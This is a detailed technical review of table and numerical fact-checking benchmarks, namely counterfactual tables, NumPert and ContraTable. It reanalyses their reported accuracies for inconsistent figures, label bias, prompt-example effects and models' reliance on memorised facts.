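| Dates, currencies and other formats | 65.32% → 78.83% | 144.2% | 89.18% → 62.16% | 151.3% |
| Negative numbers | 85.00% → 86.87% | 171.9% | 88.00% → 32.00% | 120.0% |
| Scale | 60.71% → 66.94% | 127.7% | 92.62% → 56.31% | 148.9% |
| Comparison | 37.34% → 54.60% | 91.9% | 96.05% → 75.22% | 171.3% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy rose after all five kinds of flip when the prompt had no examples, and fell after all five when it had two examples. If most flips go from entailed to contradicted, the examples pushed the model towards "entailed". But they also raised its combined accuracy on the original and flipped versions for four of the five kinds, so they didn't simply make it worse. On comparisons, its average accuracy over the two versions was 86% with examples and 46% without. The reported changes after the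 flip, −20.81% with examples and +14.67% without, make the examples look harmful.

Akhtar and colleagues argue that a model relies on spurious patterns if it handles label-preserving edits but fails on label-flipping ones. For TabFact, the wording of the claims is unlikely to be the main pattern. *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training* (Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller, 2020) reports that a BERT classifier without the table got 50.5% of the test claims right, no better than guessing. TabFact's false claims are edited copies of true ones, and workers were told to avoid simple negations. A bias towards answering "entailed" or a failure to detect that a number changed would explain the drops on TabFact claims even if the wording contained no cues.

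### Figures that don't agree

For flipped negative numbers, the main results closely match the appendix for every model except ReasTAP. Its reported change is −96.46%, but its accuracies in the appendix are 72.53% and 41.28%, a relative fall of 43%. The reported change instead matches the appendix row for word problems, where ReasTAP goes from 95.92% to 3.4%. The numbers are probably in the wrong rows. If that pair belongs to negative numbers, ReasTAP gave almost the same answers before and after the flip, like TAPEX, which is built on the same language model (BART).

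For arithmetic, the reported changes for two models don't match the accuracies in the appendix. TAPAS has a reported change of −58.62%, but its appendix accuracy is 71.15% both before and after the flip. LUNA has a reported gain of 7.07%, but its appendix accuracy falls from 73.6% to 37.5%. LUNA's appendix figures are also identical to PASTA's, so one pair may be a copying error.

When a type of probe draws on several datasets, the reported change can even have the opposite sign from the change in the appendix accuracies. On flipped numeration, DeBERTa's reported change is +4.09%, but its accuracy in the appendix falls from 61.92% to 43.68%. Akhtar and colleagues may have calculated a relative change for each dataset and then averaged them, in which case a large percentage gain on a small dataset could outweigh a loss on TabFact. For TAPAS on the same probes, the text gives a change of −45.98%,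 the main table gives −38.87%, and the appendix accuracies imply −56%.

### Swapping two cells

For the counterfactual tables, Akhtar and colleagues selected 1,000 claims with numbers from a dataset by Jena, Gupta and colleagues (*Leveraging Data Recasting to Enhance Tabular Reasoning*, 2022), who started with ToTTo. Each Wikipedia table in ToTTo comes with a one-sentence description and a list of the cells it is based on. The description served as the true claim. To make a false claim, a program replaced a value in the description with another from the same column of the table. It then swapped those two cells in the table, which made the false claim true and the true claim false.

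Their example is an election table in which Party A has 120 seats and Party B has 89.

| Claim | Original table | After swapping the names of Party A and Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Party A won 120 out of 298 seats | Entailed | Contradicted |
| Party B won 120 out of 298 seats | Contradicted | Entailed |
| There were 298 seats in total | Entailed | Entailed |

The last claim keeps its label because it doesn't depend on the swapped cells. Jena and colleagues leave rows with totals alone, since changing them would make the table inconsistent. Akhtar and colleagues use swaps that are supposed to flip every label, and they describe flips in both directions.

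These are the accuracies from their appendix.

| Model | Original table | Swapped table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 59.71% | 86.21% | 145.9% |
| DeBERTa | 43.23% | 67.24% | 110.5% |
| TAPEX | 88.70% | 77.80% | 166.5% |
| LUNA | 81.30% | 82.10% | 163.4% |
| PASTA | 83.52% | 78.43% | 162.0% |
| ReasTAP | 86.90% | 78.10% | 165.0% |
| NT5 | 80.98% | 31.23% | 112.2% |
| FlanT5, no examples | 62.50% | 70.14% | 132.6% |
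| FlanT5, two examples | 35.46% | 57.27% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 69.09% | 72.73% | 141.8% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 58.18% | 81.82% | 140.0% |
| PaLM 2, no examples | 53.85% | 80.00% | 133.9% |
| PaLM 2, two examples | 55.38% | 72.31% | 127.7% |

NT5 is the only model whose appendix figures don't match the main results. The main results give it a gain of 159.3%, the largest of any model on these tables, but in the appendix its accuracy falls from 80.98% to 31.23%, a loss of 61%. A rise from 31.23% to 80.98% would be exactly 159.3%, so one of the two tables has the figures reversed. The appendix version is somewhat more plausible, because the other three number-focused models scored 81% to 87% on the originals. This matters because Akhtar and colleagues cite the large gains of NT5 and TAPAS on counterfactual tables as a possible sign of label bias.

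### Does the rise show label bias?

In their appendix, Akhtar and colleagues write that accuracy should ideally be similar on the original and counterfactual tables. They conclude from TAPAS and DeBERTa's much higher accuracy on the counterfactual tables that "models are biased toward one label", but they don't say which label.

Whether a bias can raise accuracy depends on the mix of labels. Let $e$ be the share of originals that are entailed. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of entailed items right and a share $b$ of contradicted items right, with both versions equally difficult. If every label flips, then

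$$A_{\text{orig}} = ea + (1-e)b, \qquad A_{\text{flip}} = (1-e)a + eb$$

and the difference is

$$A_{\text{flip}} - A_{\text{orig}} = (2e-1)(b-a)$$

With balanced labels, the difference is zero. The more lopsided they are, the more a bias can raise or lower accuracy.

This gives a minimum for how lopsided the original gold labels must have been. TAPAS's two accuracies add up to 1.459, which is also $a + b$. Neither share can be above 1, so they can differ by at most 0.541. For a bias to produce the whole 26.5-point rise, $2e-1$ must be at least 0.49, so at least 74.5% of the originals must have had the same gold label. For DeBERTa, the minimum is 63.4%.

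In Jena and colleagues' full set of claims based on ToTTo, 493,000 claims are entailed and 357,000 are contradicted, so 58% are entailed. This split is too balanced for label bias alone to explain either rise. The 1,000 claims that Akhtar and colleagues selected could have a different split, but their paper doesn't report it.

Even if the set were lopsided, TAPAS would be doing more than favouring one label. By the sum rule, and assuming proper pairing, it got both versions of at least 46% of the pairs right, while a model that always gives the same answer gets both right in none. If all the originals were entailed, TAPAS would have a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.3 and a moderate lean towards "contradicted" ($c = 0.42$), while DeBERTa would have a similar lean ($c = 0.31$) but a $d'$ of only 0.3. Label bias therefore describes DeBERTa's result much better than TAPAS's.

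TAPAS lost accuracy on four of the five kinds of claim marked as flipped, and DeBERTa on all five. On negative numbers, for instance, TAPAS fell from 59.38% to 20.9% and DeBERTa from 69.81% to 40.8%. If those flips mostly went from entailed to contradicted, both models leaned towards "entailed". That lean could raise accuracy on the swapped tables only if most of the original claims there were contradicted, but most claims in Jena and colleagues' full set are entailed. PaLM 2 and the two-example version of GPT-3.5 also lost accuracy on flipped claims and gained it on swapped tables. Either the selected claims were mostly contradicted, or the models favoured different labels on different datasets, or something other than label bias raised the scores.

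The test set may have been much smaller than 1,000. All four GPT-3.5 accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 55, such as 32/55 and 45/55, and all four PaLM 2 accuracies match a whole number out of 65. If those were the sample sizes, GPT-3.5's zero-shot rise came from two more correct answers. The accuracies of TAPAS and DeBERTa on swapped tables equal 50/58 and 39/58, but their accuracies on the originals don't match a whole number out of 58, so the two sets may have had different sizes. With 58 items, the margin of error for TAPAS's 86% is about 9 points. Chance alone probably didn't cause TAPAS's rise, but it's doubtful that the original and swapped tables were fully paired, so the estimate that TAPAS got at least 46% of pairs right is also doubtful.

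Swapping cells could make some claims easier to judge, for example by putting a large number in a row where it looks absurd. The swapped tables weren't easier for every model, since TAPEX, PASTA and ReasTAP each lost between 5 and 11 points on them. Wrong labels could also have affected the scores. When five people checked 50 of Jena and colleagues' ToTTo items, their majority judgement matched the gold label for only 78%. Most of the mismatches were items they considered neutral or couldn't agree on. TAPAS scored higher than that on swapped tables, at 86.21%, although the claims with numbers may have had cleaner labels.

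Eisenschlos and colleagues had also trained TAPAS beforehand on 4.1 million pairs of true and supposedly false statements about Wikipedia tables. They made the false statements by replacing a name, date or number with another from the same column. For a table of golfers' earnings, "Greg Norman is Australian" might become "Billy Mayfair is Australian". Swapping values in a table creates the same kind of mismatch between a claim and a row, so this training could have given TAPAS a real advantage.

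It could also have taught TAPAS to answer "contradicted" too readily. Eisenschlos and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand. When the original sentence also mentioned another cell from the same row, as "Australian" does here, the table refuted 82% of the supposedly false statements. Otherwise it refuted only 22%. Only 546,000 of the 4.1 million pairs were of the first kind, so the tables probably refuted about 30% of these supposedly false statements overall. TAPAS also trained on 3.7 million pairs of true and false statements that a program generated from the tables by fixed rules, so the doubtful labels were only part of what it learned from. On their own, the pairs with replaced names, dates and numbers still raised the accuracy of a smaller version of TAPAS on TabFact from 69.9% to 75.2%. But TAPAS's earlier training can't explain why DeBERTa, which didn't have it, gained almost as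 much on the swapped tables.

A TAPAS model with this same training did worse on swapped tables. *Framework for Recasting Table-to-Text Generation Data for Tabular Inference*, a workshop paper by Jena, Gupta and colleagues, tested it on claims made from ToTTo. The large version scored 65.6% on ordinary test sets and 58.8% on counterfactual data, and the smaller version fell by the same amount. The comparison isn't exact, because their model had learned the task from TabFact and their counterfactual data included new claims written for the swapped tables.

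The result still makes it less likely that swapped tables are generally easier for TAPAS or that its earlier training prepared it especially well for them. It isn't evidence against label bias, because Jena and colleagues kept the two labels close to equal, so favouring either one would have had little effect on accuracy. A bias towards one label, combined with a lopsided selection of claims, remains a plausible explanation for the rise that Akhtar and colleagues found, but confirming it would require the accuracy for each gold label.

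## True claims made false by changing a number (NumPert)

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) adapts Akhtar and colleagues' types of edit and applies them to real claims by politicians and others. Every flip changes the label from "true" to "false", which correspond to entailed and contradicted. The models tested include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Claims, edits and prompts

The claims come from *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of 15,514 claims from fact-checking websites that contain numbers or dates. Aarnes and Setty used 260 true and 604 false claims and left out those labelled "conflicting". They also removed the summary of the verdict from the evidence, so that a model had to rely on the rest of the text.

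They edited the numbers in six ways. The last column gives the number of true claims that each edit made false.

| Edit | Original | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false | Flipped claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 12 | twelve | fifteen | 213 |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1,000 dollars | about 1,200 dollars | 170 |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent | 188 |
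| Random replacement | 100,000 | – | 423,823 | 213 |
| Masking | 100,000 | – | ####### | 213 |
| Negative number | 4% | – | −4% | 51 |

Aarnes and Setty made the same edits to false claims, which stayed false. They didn't try to make any of these claims true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and writing a true version often isn't feasible. For example, one of the false claims is that 36,000 people will die each year if Republicans repeal the Affordable Care Act, and it isn't obvious which number would make it true.

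NumPert checked its altered claims by hand and removed invalid ones, but at least one doubtful item seems to remain. The item is the claim that young people took up more than 1 million of the more than 2 million work opportunities created. The evidence gives 1.1 million and 2.5 million, which fits the claim as quoted in the paper. The paper still counts "false" as the right answer and attributes the model's different verdict to overthinking.

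NumPert tested each model with up to three prompts. The first contained only instructions, the second added one true and one false example, and the third replaced those examples with six altered claims, one for each kind of edit. The main results cover eight models, three of them both with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before the answer).

### How one-way flips reward a lean towards "false"

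Aarnes and Setty judge robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on flipped claims with its accuracy on unaltered true claims. By that measure, a model that called everything false would look extremely robust. None of the main models does that, but all are more accurate on unaltered false claims than on unaltered true ones. Below are some of the results for prompts without examples, including both kinds of range edit.

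| Model | Unaltered, true | Unaltered, false | Range, stays true | Range, made false | Sum for ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.00% | 96.52% | 55.32% | 91.49% | 146.8% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 85.38% | 93.05% | 79.79% | 75.00% | 154.8% |
| GPT-5 | 76.15% | 95.20% | 73.40% | 92.02% | 165.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.69% | 93.21% | 43.92% | 93.09% | 137.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.54% | 92.05% | 61.70% | 90.43% | 152.1% |
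| Llama 3.3-70B | 87.32% | 93.67% | 70.21% | 82.45% | 152.7% |

Averaged over the two versions of the ranges, GPT-4o-Mini got 77.4% right and GPT-4o 73.4%. GPT-4o was 16 points ahead on the flipped ranges but 24 points behind on ranges that contain the correct number, where it rejected almost half of the true claims. A test with only the flipped ranges would make GPT-4o look much more robust, because its accuracy on them is 11 points higher than on unaltered true claims, while GPT-4o-Mini's is 10 points lower.

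GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Mini distinguish correct ranges from incorrect ones about equally well. Both have a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.5, counting "true" answers to true claims as hits. GPT-4o-Mini has the higher average only because its criterion is close to neutral, at −0.08, while GPT-4o's is 0.62, a clear lean towards "false".

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest accuracy of any model on flipped ranges and the lowest on ranges that stay true. Aarnes and Setty say that it offers the best balance without altered examples, partly because it leads on flipped ranges. But its total on ranges is the worst of any model in the main results.

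Gemini accepted 83% of the unaltered true claims, so a general preference for "false" can't fully explain this. It seems to be biased against ranges in particular. When a random number replaced the original and the claim kept its ordinary form, Gemini correctly rejected 96.71% of the flipped claims. Aarnes and Setty interpret the high scores on flipped ranges and approximations as a preference for approximate values over exact ones. The results on claims that stayed true suggest the opposite, because without examples, every model in the main results did worse on true approximations than on unaltered true claims, and all but o3 did worse on true ranges.

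Accuracy on unaltered false claims is a better baseline for the flipped claims, because both are false. On four kinds of flip, GPT-5's accuracy was 10 to 17 points higher than on unaltered true claims, but 2 to 9 points lower than its 95.20% on unaltered false claims. This baseline isn't perfect either, since the unaltered claims may be false for more obvious reasons than a wrong number.

In the follow-up *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) acknowledge that a tendency to answer "false" inflates scores on flipped claims. This tendency can be strong in fact-checking. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-70B answered "refutes" for over 85% of the claims in a climate dataset, though that label was correct for less than 20% of them.

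### Six examples with the same answer

The third prompt contains a warning that the numbers in the evidence may not match the claim. It then gives six altered claims, for all of which the answer is "false", with a sentence of evidence for each. For example, one claim is that Saturn has 789 moons, and the evidence is that Saturn has 274.

With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking got about 87% to 92% right on every kind of flip except masking. Its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 71.54% to 63.08%, or 22 fewer correct out of 260. The table compares the results with and without the six examples.

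| Edit | True claims | False or flipped claims | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.54% → 63.08% | 92.05% → 93.54% | 1.98 → 1.85 |
| Numeration | 71.76% → 63.38% | 82.63% → 86.85% | 1.52 → 1.46 |
| Approximation | 68.24% → 57.65% | 88.82% → 91.76% | 1.69 → 1.58 |
| Range | 61.70% → 54.79% | 90.43% → 90.96% | 1.60 → 1.46 |

The model answered "false" more often in every row, and its sensitivity fell slightly. These figures fit a shift in bias much better than an improvement in checking numbers.

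Aarnes and Setty read the model's reasoning and found that the examples made it stricter. In one altered claim, New York receives about $13,200 in federal money per Covid case, while the figure in the evidence is $12,000. The model accepted this claim without examples, treating such differences as minor, but rejected it with examples because the numbers didn't match. This strictness helps catch altered numbers, but many true political claims use loose figures, and a model that accepts only exact matches will reject those too. Accuracy figures can't distinguish a stricter standard for numbers from a general preference for "false", because both produce more "false" answers to true and false claims alike.

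By contrast, the model's accuracy on negative numbers rose from 58.82% to 88.24%, far more than its small general shift towards "false" would produce. One of the prompt's six examples gives US inflation as −2.9% when it was 2.9%, which probably taught the model that a minus sign matters.

The same prompt also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. Its accuracy on ranges that stay true rose from 43.92% to 53.19%, even though the only range in the prompt was false. Its accuracy on flipped ranges rose slightly, and its accuracy on unaltered true claims barely changed. Its $d'$ for ranges rose from 1.3 to 1.7, so the examples can do more than shift the bias.

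In the follow-up, Aarnes and Setty tried the prompt on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on flipped claims rose from 62.80% to 78.50%, and accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 86.35% to 73.93%. Combined accuracy on the two versions of each edit was again mixed, rising by 9 points for numeration, falling by 11 for approximations and hardly changing for ranges. The figures for the prompt with examples count any answer that contained a readable label. The original scoring rules required an exact format and would have excluded 58% of the answers.

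Other experiments also differ in how strongly one-sided examples influenced the model. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small base models eight examples with the same label and tested them on items where the other label was correct. None got more than 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. Gemini lost much less, 8 points, but it is a larger model trained to follow instructions.

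In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found that skewing a prompt's examples toward acceptance made Llama 3.1-8B accept more answers, but skewing them toward rejection had little effect. They gave the model four worked examples, then asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. In one dataset, it accepted 86% of the answers when three of the examples were acceptances, while people accepted 56.5%. When three were rejections, it accepted 58%, about the same as with balanced examples. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and a prompt with only rejections might have had more effect.

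In NumPert, the prompt with one true and one false example often moved models towards "true". Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 82.45% to 57.98% on claims made false by changing a number to a range, and rose from 70.21% to 85.64% on claims that stayed true after such a change. The order of the examples could be one reason, since the true one appears to come last. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that models tend to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt.

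The true example may also have taught the models to be lenient. It claims that a pension fund has a quarter of a billion dollars and needs 1.2 billion, which would make it 21% funded, but the evidence gives 31.4%, at least in the excerpt that Aarnes and Setty print.

### Masked numbers and minus signs

Masking caused the lowest scores by far. Without examples, no model in the main results called more than 26% of the masked claims false, which was the answer scored as correct. One such claim is that a state government bought more than $######### worth of vehicles in two years. Gemini with thinking treated the symbols as a placeholder, found a figure of 11 million dollars in the evidence and answered "true".

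The results for claims that were false from the start help to explain these scores. GPT-5 answered "true" to 80% of the masked true claims and "false" to 96% of the masked false ones, compared with 76% and 95% for the unaltered versions. So its verdicts were much the same with or without the number. A general bias towards "true" can't explain this, and a failure to compare numbers doesn't seem to either, because a masked claim has no number to compare.

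The claim about vehicles seems impossible to check as written and doesn't give a wrong amount, so "false" is hard to defend as the answer. The prompt offers only "true" and "false", so a model has to either complete the claim or reject it as incomplete. A label for insufficient information would suit these items better. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) applies that standard to missing evidence, where the correct response is to switch to "not enough info" instead of the opposite label. It removes parts of the evidence, not the claim, but the same reasoning applies.

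Qwen3-32B's score on masked claims rose from 16.43% to 67.61% with the six examples, one of which is a masked claim with the answer "false". The model may just have learned from that example how the test's makers wanted it to treat masks. Gemini with thinking turned off was given the same example and improved by only 3 points.

The case for "false" is stronger with negative numbers. An inflation rate of −2.9% means that prices fell, so evidence that the rate was 2.9% contradicts it. Many models dismissed the minus sign as a typing error or a misplaced hyphen. That is a mistake when the negative value makes sense, but it can be reasonable when the value is impossible, such as an unemployment rate of −4%, which a human reader would probably take to mean 4%. A strict fact-checker would still reject that claim as printed, so the scores partly depend on how literally a model interprets claims.

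There are also only 51 flipped claims with negative numbers, so each is worth about 2 points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Llama 3.3-70B had the highest score without examples, at 62.75%, but it got only two more claims right than Gemini with thinking.

### Newer models and training on flipped claims

In the follow-up, Aarnes and Setty tested GPT-5.4 Pro, which had the same weaknesses as the models in NumPert. It scored 17.00% on masked claims and 39.22% on negative numbers, but 86% to 93% on the other four kinds of flip. It scored higher than GPT-5 on ranges, with 82.39% on those that stay true and 93.44% on those made false.

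In the follow-up's main comparison, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% on flipped claims, while a version of Qwen3-8B trained on all six kinds of edit averaged 97.7%. Most of that gap comes from the two disputed edits. Without them, and with the other four weighted by their number of claims, the averages are about 90% and 97%. The trained model had seen how the test labels masked claims, while GPT-5.4 Pro had to guess.

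Results on flipped claims alone can be misleading, as other versions of Qwen3-8B in the follow-up show. These are their results for ranges, after training on different claims.

| Training claims | Range, stays true | Range, made false | Range, false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 95.26% | 9.47% | 96.92% |
| Unaltered and randomly replaced numbers | 18.42% | 93.68% | 99.53% |
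| Unaltered and all six edits | 93.16% | 95.79% | 95.02% |

The model trained only on unaltered claims seems to always answer "true" when tested on originally true claims, but it correctly labelled 97% of the claims that were false from the start. It had probably learned to judge a claim by its wording or the gist of the evidence, without checking the number. The model trained on random replacements has almost the opposite problem, which Aarnes and Setty describe as a reflex to distrust numbers. It rejected more than four fifths of the true ranges, but if it were tested only on flipped ranges, it would seem nearly as good as the model trained on all six edits.

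The last model does well in all three columns, so its success doesn't come only from a bias towards answering "false". To test whether it had learned to compare numbers in general, Aarnes and Setty used VitaminC, a dataset in which the claim stays the same while a real Wikipedia revision changes the evidence. They selected 5,227 pairs in which a number in the evidence decides the answer. In each pair, one version of the evidence supports the claim and the other refutes it.

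The trained model got both versions right in only 54.45% of these pairs, compared with 84.25% for Qwen3-8B before training. It wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 15.0%, so it erred more often towards "true". In one case, it decided that earnings of $24.9 million supported a claim of more than $25 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works when an edit moves the claim's number far from the one in the evidence but fails when the claim sets a limit. Training on both kinds of data raised the share of pairs with two correct answers to 97.15% and did not reduce performance on the altered QuanTemp claims.

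Anyone who changes the evidence must also decide which answer counts as correct. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, altered the evidence for claims from QuanTemp and two other collections but kept the real-world verdict as the correct answer. When GPT-4o-Mini had consistently given the right verdict without evidence, it kept that verdict in only 40% of cases after reading the altered text. Sun and colleagues count the other 60% as failures to resist misleading evidence. If the task were to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, most of those answers would count as correct.

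## A football database with its facts replaced (ContraTable)

A model tested on NumPert can only answer "true" or "false". ContraTable, a test that Wang and Liu published in June 2026, mostly asks for a value from a table instead, such as a capital city or a stadium. A preference for one label can't produce such a value, so when a model does worse on the altered tables, the most likely cause is reliance on prior knowledge.

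### Altering a whole database

The original facts come from the football website Transfermarkt, whose data covers more than 37,000 players and 400 clubs. The questions are about transfers from 2023 to 2025 and the players, clubs and countries involved. Wang and Liu chose football because models probably already know many of these facts.

Wang and Liu made a second version of the database by replacing facts about countries, clubs and players. They exchanged names and categories one for one, so that every value moved and none was used twice. If Norway gets Peru's capital, Peru gets another country's capital, and so on until one country gets Oslo. They changed dates of birth and heights by small, realistic amounts. They also changed linked fields together, so a country's code still matches its name. They left the records of games and transfers alone, along with the keys, which are the identifiers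 that connect rows in different tables. A question that needs several tables can therefore be answered by following the same links between tables in both versions.

### Questions and grading

The 214 questions have three levels. These examples are lightly reworded from the version of the paper in which Wang and Liu print them.

| Level | Questions | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
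| 1 | 61 | Read a value from one row of one table | What capital city does the table list for [country]? |
| 2 | 79 | Follow links between tables (a join), then read a value | What capital city do the tables list for [player]'s country of citizenship? |
| 3 | 74 | Work out which rows matter, often from dates, then compare, count or combine them | On [date], was [player]'s club in a country on the same continent as his country of citizenship? |

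GPT-5.5 drafted the questions' wording, and Wang and Liu edited it. A program then worked out the correct answer to each question from each database. It filled in the blanks in the questions separately for the two versions, so matched questions share the same wording and steps but may name different players.

The prompt contains the rows needed for the answer and a sample of other rows, but doesn't identify the database they come from. Its instructions are to use only these tables and to give a short answer followed by a brief explanation. GPT-4o then compares the whole response with the correct answer and the supporting rows and marks it right or wrong.

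### The gap at each level

| Model | Level 1, original → altered | Level 2, original → altered | Level 3, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7% → 98.4% | 92.4% → 72.2% | 59.5% → 44.6% |
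| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8% → 86.9% | 74.7% → 43.0% | 45.9% → 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3% → 65.6% | 63.3% → 34.2% | 43.2% → 35.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8% → 57.4% | 30.4% → 16.5% | 29.7% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9% → 34.4% | 10.1% → 7.6% | 28.4% → 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 18.0% → 1.6% | 0% → 1.3% | 0% → 0% |

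GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy doesn't change at level 1, but it falls by 10.13 points at level 2 and 18.92 at level 3. Qwen3.5-9B loses only 1.64 points at level 1 but 20.25 at level 2. Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows as questions get harder because models then rely more on familiar facts.

That trend holds up well from level 1 to level 2, where the gap grows for all seven models that got more than 60% of the original level 2 questions right. But from level 2 to level 3, the gap shrinks for seven of the ten models, and GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the stronger models for which it grows.

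Wang and Liu point out that a model with low accuracy on the originals has less room to fall. Dividing each gap by the original accuracy allows for this, but even then the loss grows from level 2 to level 3 for only two of the nine models that got any of these questions right. It rises from 11% to 25% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 22% to 25% for Gemma-4-E4B. It shrinks for the other seven, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which goes from 55% to 23%.

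Even the growth in GPT-5.4-Mini's gap could be due to chance. Each question at level 3 counts for about 1.35 points, so GPT-5.4-Mini's 18.92-point gap there amounts to 14 questions, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's 5.4-point gap to only four. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grows by 8.8 points from level 2 to level 3, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, even under the most favourable assumption, that no question went from wrong to right.

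The level 3 gaps may also be smaller because some of the answers didn't change. If every "Europe" in the database becomes "Asia" and every "Asia" becomes "Africa", two countries that shared a continent still share one. The number of transfers a player made also stays the same, because the transfer records weren't changed. A model that answers such questions from memory still gets them right. Wang and Liu don't report how many answers differ between the two databases.

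### Recalled facts and misread tables

The best evidence that models recall facts instead of reading them from the table comes from simple lookups, the easiest questions. Changing a cell's contents doesn't make it harder to read, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 54 of the 61 original lookups right and only 42 of the altered ones. The other small Llama models and Qwen3.5-2B each got 7 to 10 fewer right after the change. It's hard to see what could cause this except prior knowledge, which these models evidently fall back on even when the question is easy.

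At level 2, prior knowledge could also widen the gap by raising the score on the original database. Suppose a question asks for the capital of a Norwegian player's country. A model that fails to connect the two tables can still answer "Oslo" from prior knowledge, but that knowledge can't make up for the same failure on the altered tables. The model then gets the altered question wrong because it failed to connect the tables, not because it favoured remembered facts over their contents.

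The wrong answers would help distinguish these cases. Suppose the altered database lists the player as Japanese, Lima as Japan's capital, and Cairo as Norway's (invented values, since Wang and Liu don't print theirs).

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lima | The model read both facts from the tables (correct) |
| Oslo | It recalled the player's country and its capital |
| Tokyo | It read the player's country but recalled the capital |
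| Cairo | It recalled the player's country but read the capital |
| Any other city | Some other error, such as reading the wrong row |

Wang and Liu report only whether each response was right. For cases where a model's result changed, they also read the explanations and found that many cited real-world facts. That supports their account, but they give no count, and the models wrote each explanation after answering, so it may be a made-up justification. They plan to check whether wrong answers match the original database, and to ask the questions without any tables. Asking without tables would measure prior knowledge more directly than the claim-only comparison on InfoTabS did.

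### Other possible causes of the gap

Models might score lower on altered questions simply because those questions are harder. *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check on this, using questions about athletes' medals. When GPT-4o read the tables, it got 56.57% of the original questions right and 42.35% of the altered ones. When it instead saw only how the database was organised, with none of the values, and wrote a query in the database language SQL for a program to run, it got 65.22% and 60.94% right. If the altered questions needed more complicated logic, their queries would also be harder to write, so the small gap suggests that they didn't.

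The altered tables could still have been harder to read. When GPT-4o read tables directly, it scored 24 points lower on large tables than on small ones, but the gap was only 3 points when it wrote queries. Longer tables in the altered set could therefore produce the pattern on their own, and the two sets weren't matched (578 original questions and 699 altered). ContraTable has less of this problem because its questions come in pairs and Wang and Liu limited the number of rows.

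Errors may also come from the grader. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a randomly chosen one of the same type, so that it contradicted what the judge knew. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions and from 98.0% to 70.9% on PopQA, a set made up largely of "who" questions. The judges did worst on answers that matched the new reference, which they often rejected. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with a judge's own belief.

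So GPT-4o might mark a model wrong for correctly reading from the altered database that Norway's capital is Lima, which would lower scores only on that database. The effect is unlikely to be large, because GPT-4o accepted all 61 altered lookups from both GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and level 2 questions ask for the same sorts of facts. Wang and Liu had also checked a sample of GPT-4o's grading by hand and revised its instructions several times.

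The models might have done better if ContraTable's prompt had requested step-by-step reasoning instead of the answer first. The evidence on this is mixed. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, step-by-step prompting widened GPT-4o's accuracy gap between original and altered questions from 14 to 21 points, because accuracy rose by 13 points on the original questions but only 6 on the altered ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap narrowed slightly, from 13 to 11 points. Training a model to reason may help more than prompting it to. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-30B as judges. On the science questions, the ordinary version lost 49.3 points after the swap, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

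### Sorting answers three ways

In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (July 2026), Ren overwrites one or two cells in real tables and scores answers as matching the table, the real-world fact, or neither. Some changes are extreme, such as an Italian GDP of $50. Others are small, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, just below Monte Rosa. Ren reports 20 pairwise comparisons for each kind of change.

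| Model | Extreme changes, table only | Extreme changes, with tools | Small changes, table only | Small changes, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16/20 | 16/20 | 10/20 | 18/20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15/20 | 20/20 | 8/20 | 20/20 |

The figures count answers that match the table, and the tools let the model look up cells and do calculations. Every other answer matched the real-world fact, but this is weak evidence of recall because a question with two options leaves almost no room for a third kind of answer. If the altered table makes Monte Rosa higher, the only wrong choice is Mont Blanc, which is also the real-world answer. A model that misread the table or guessed wrong would also appear to be recalling the fact, and guessing would produce a score of 10 out of 20 on average.

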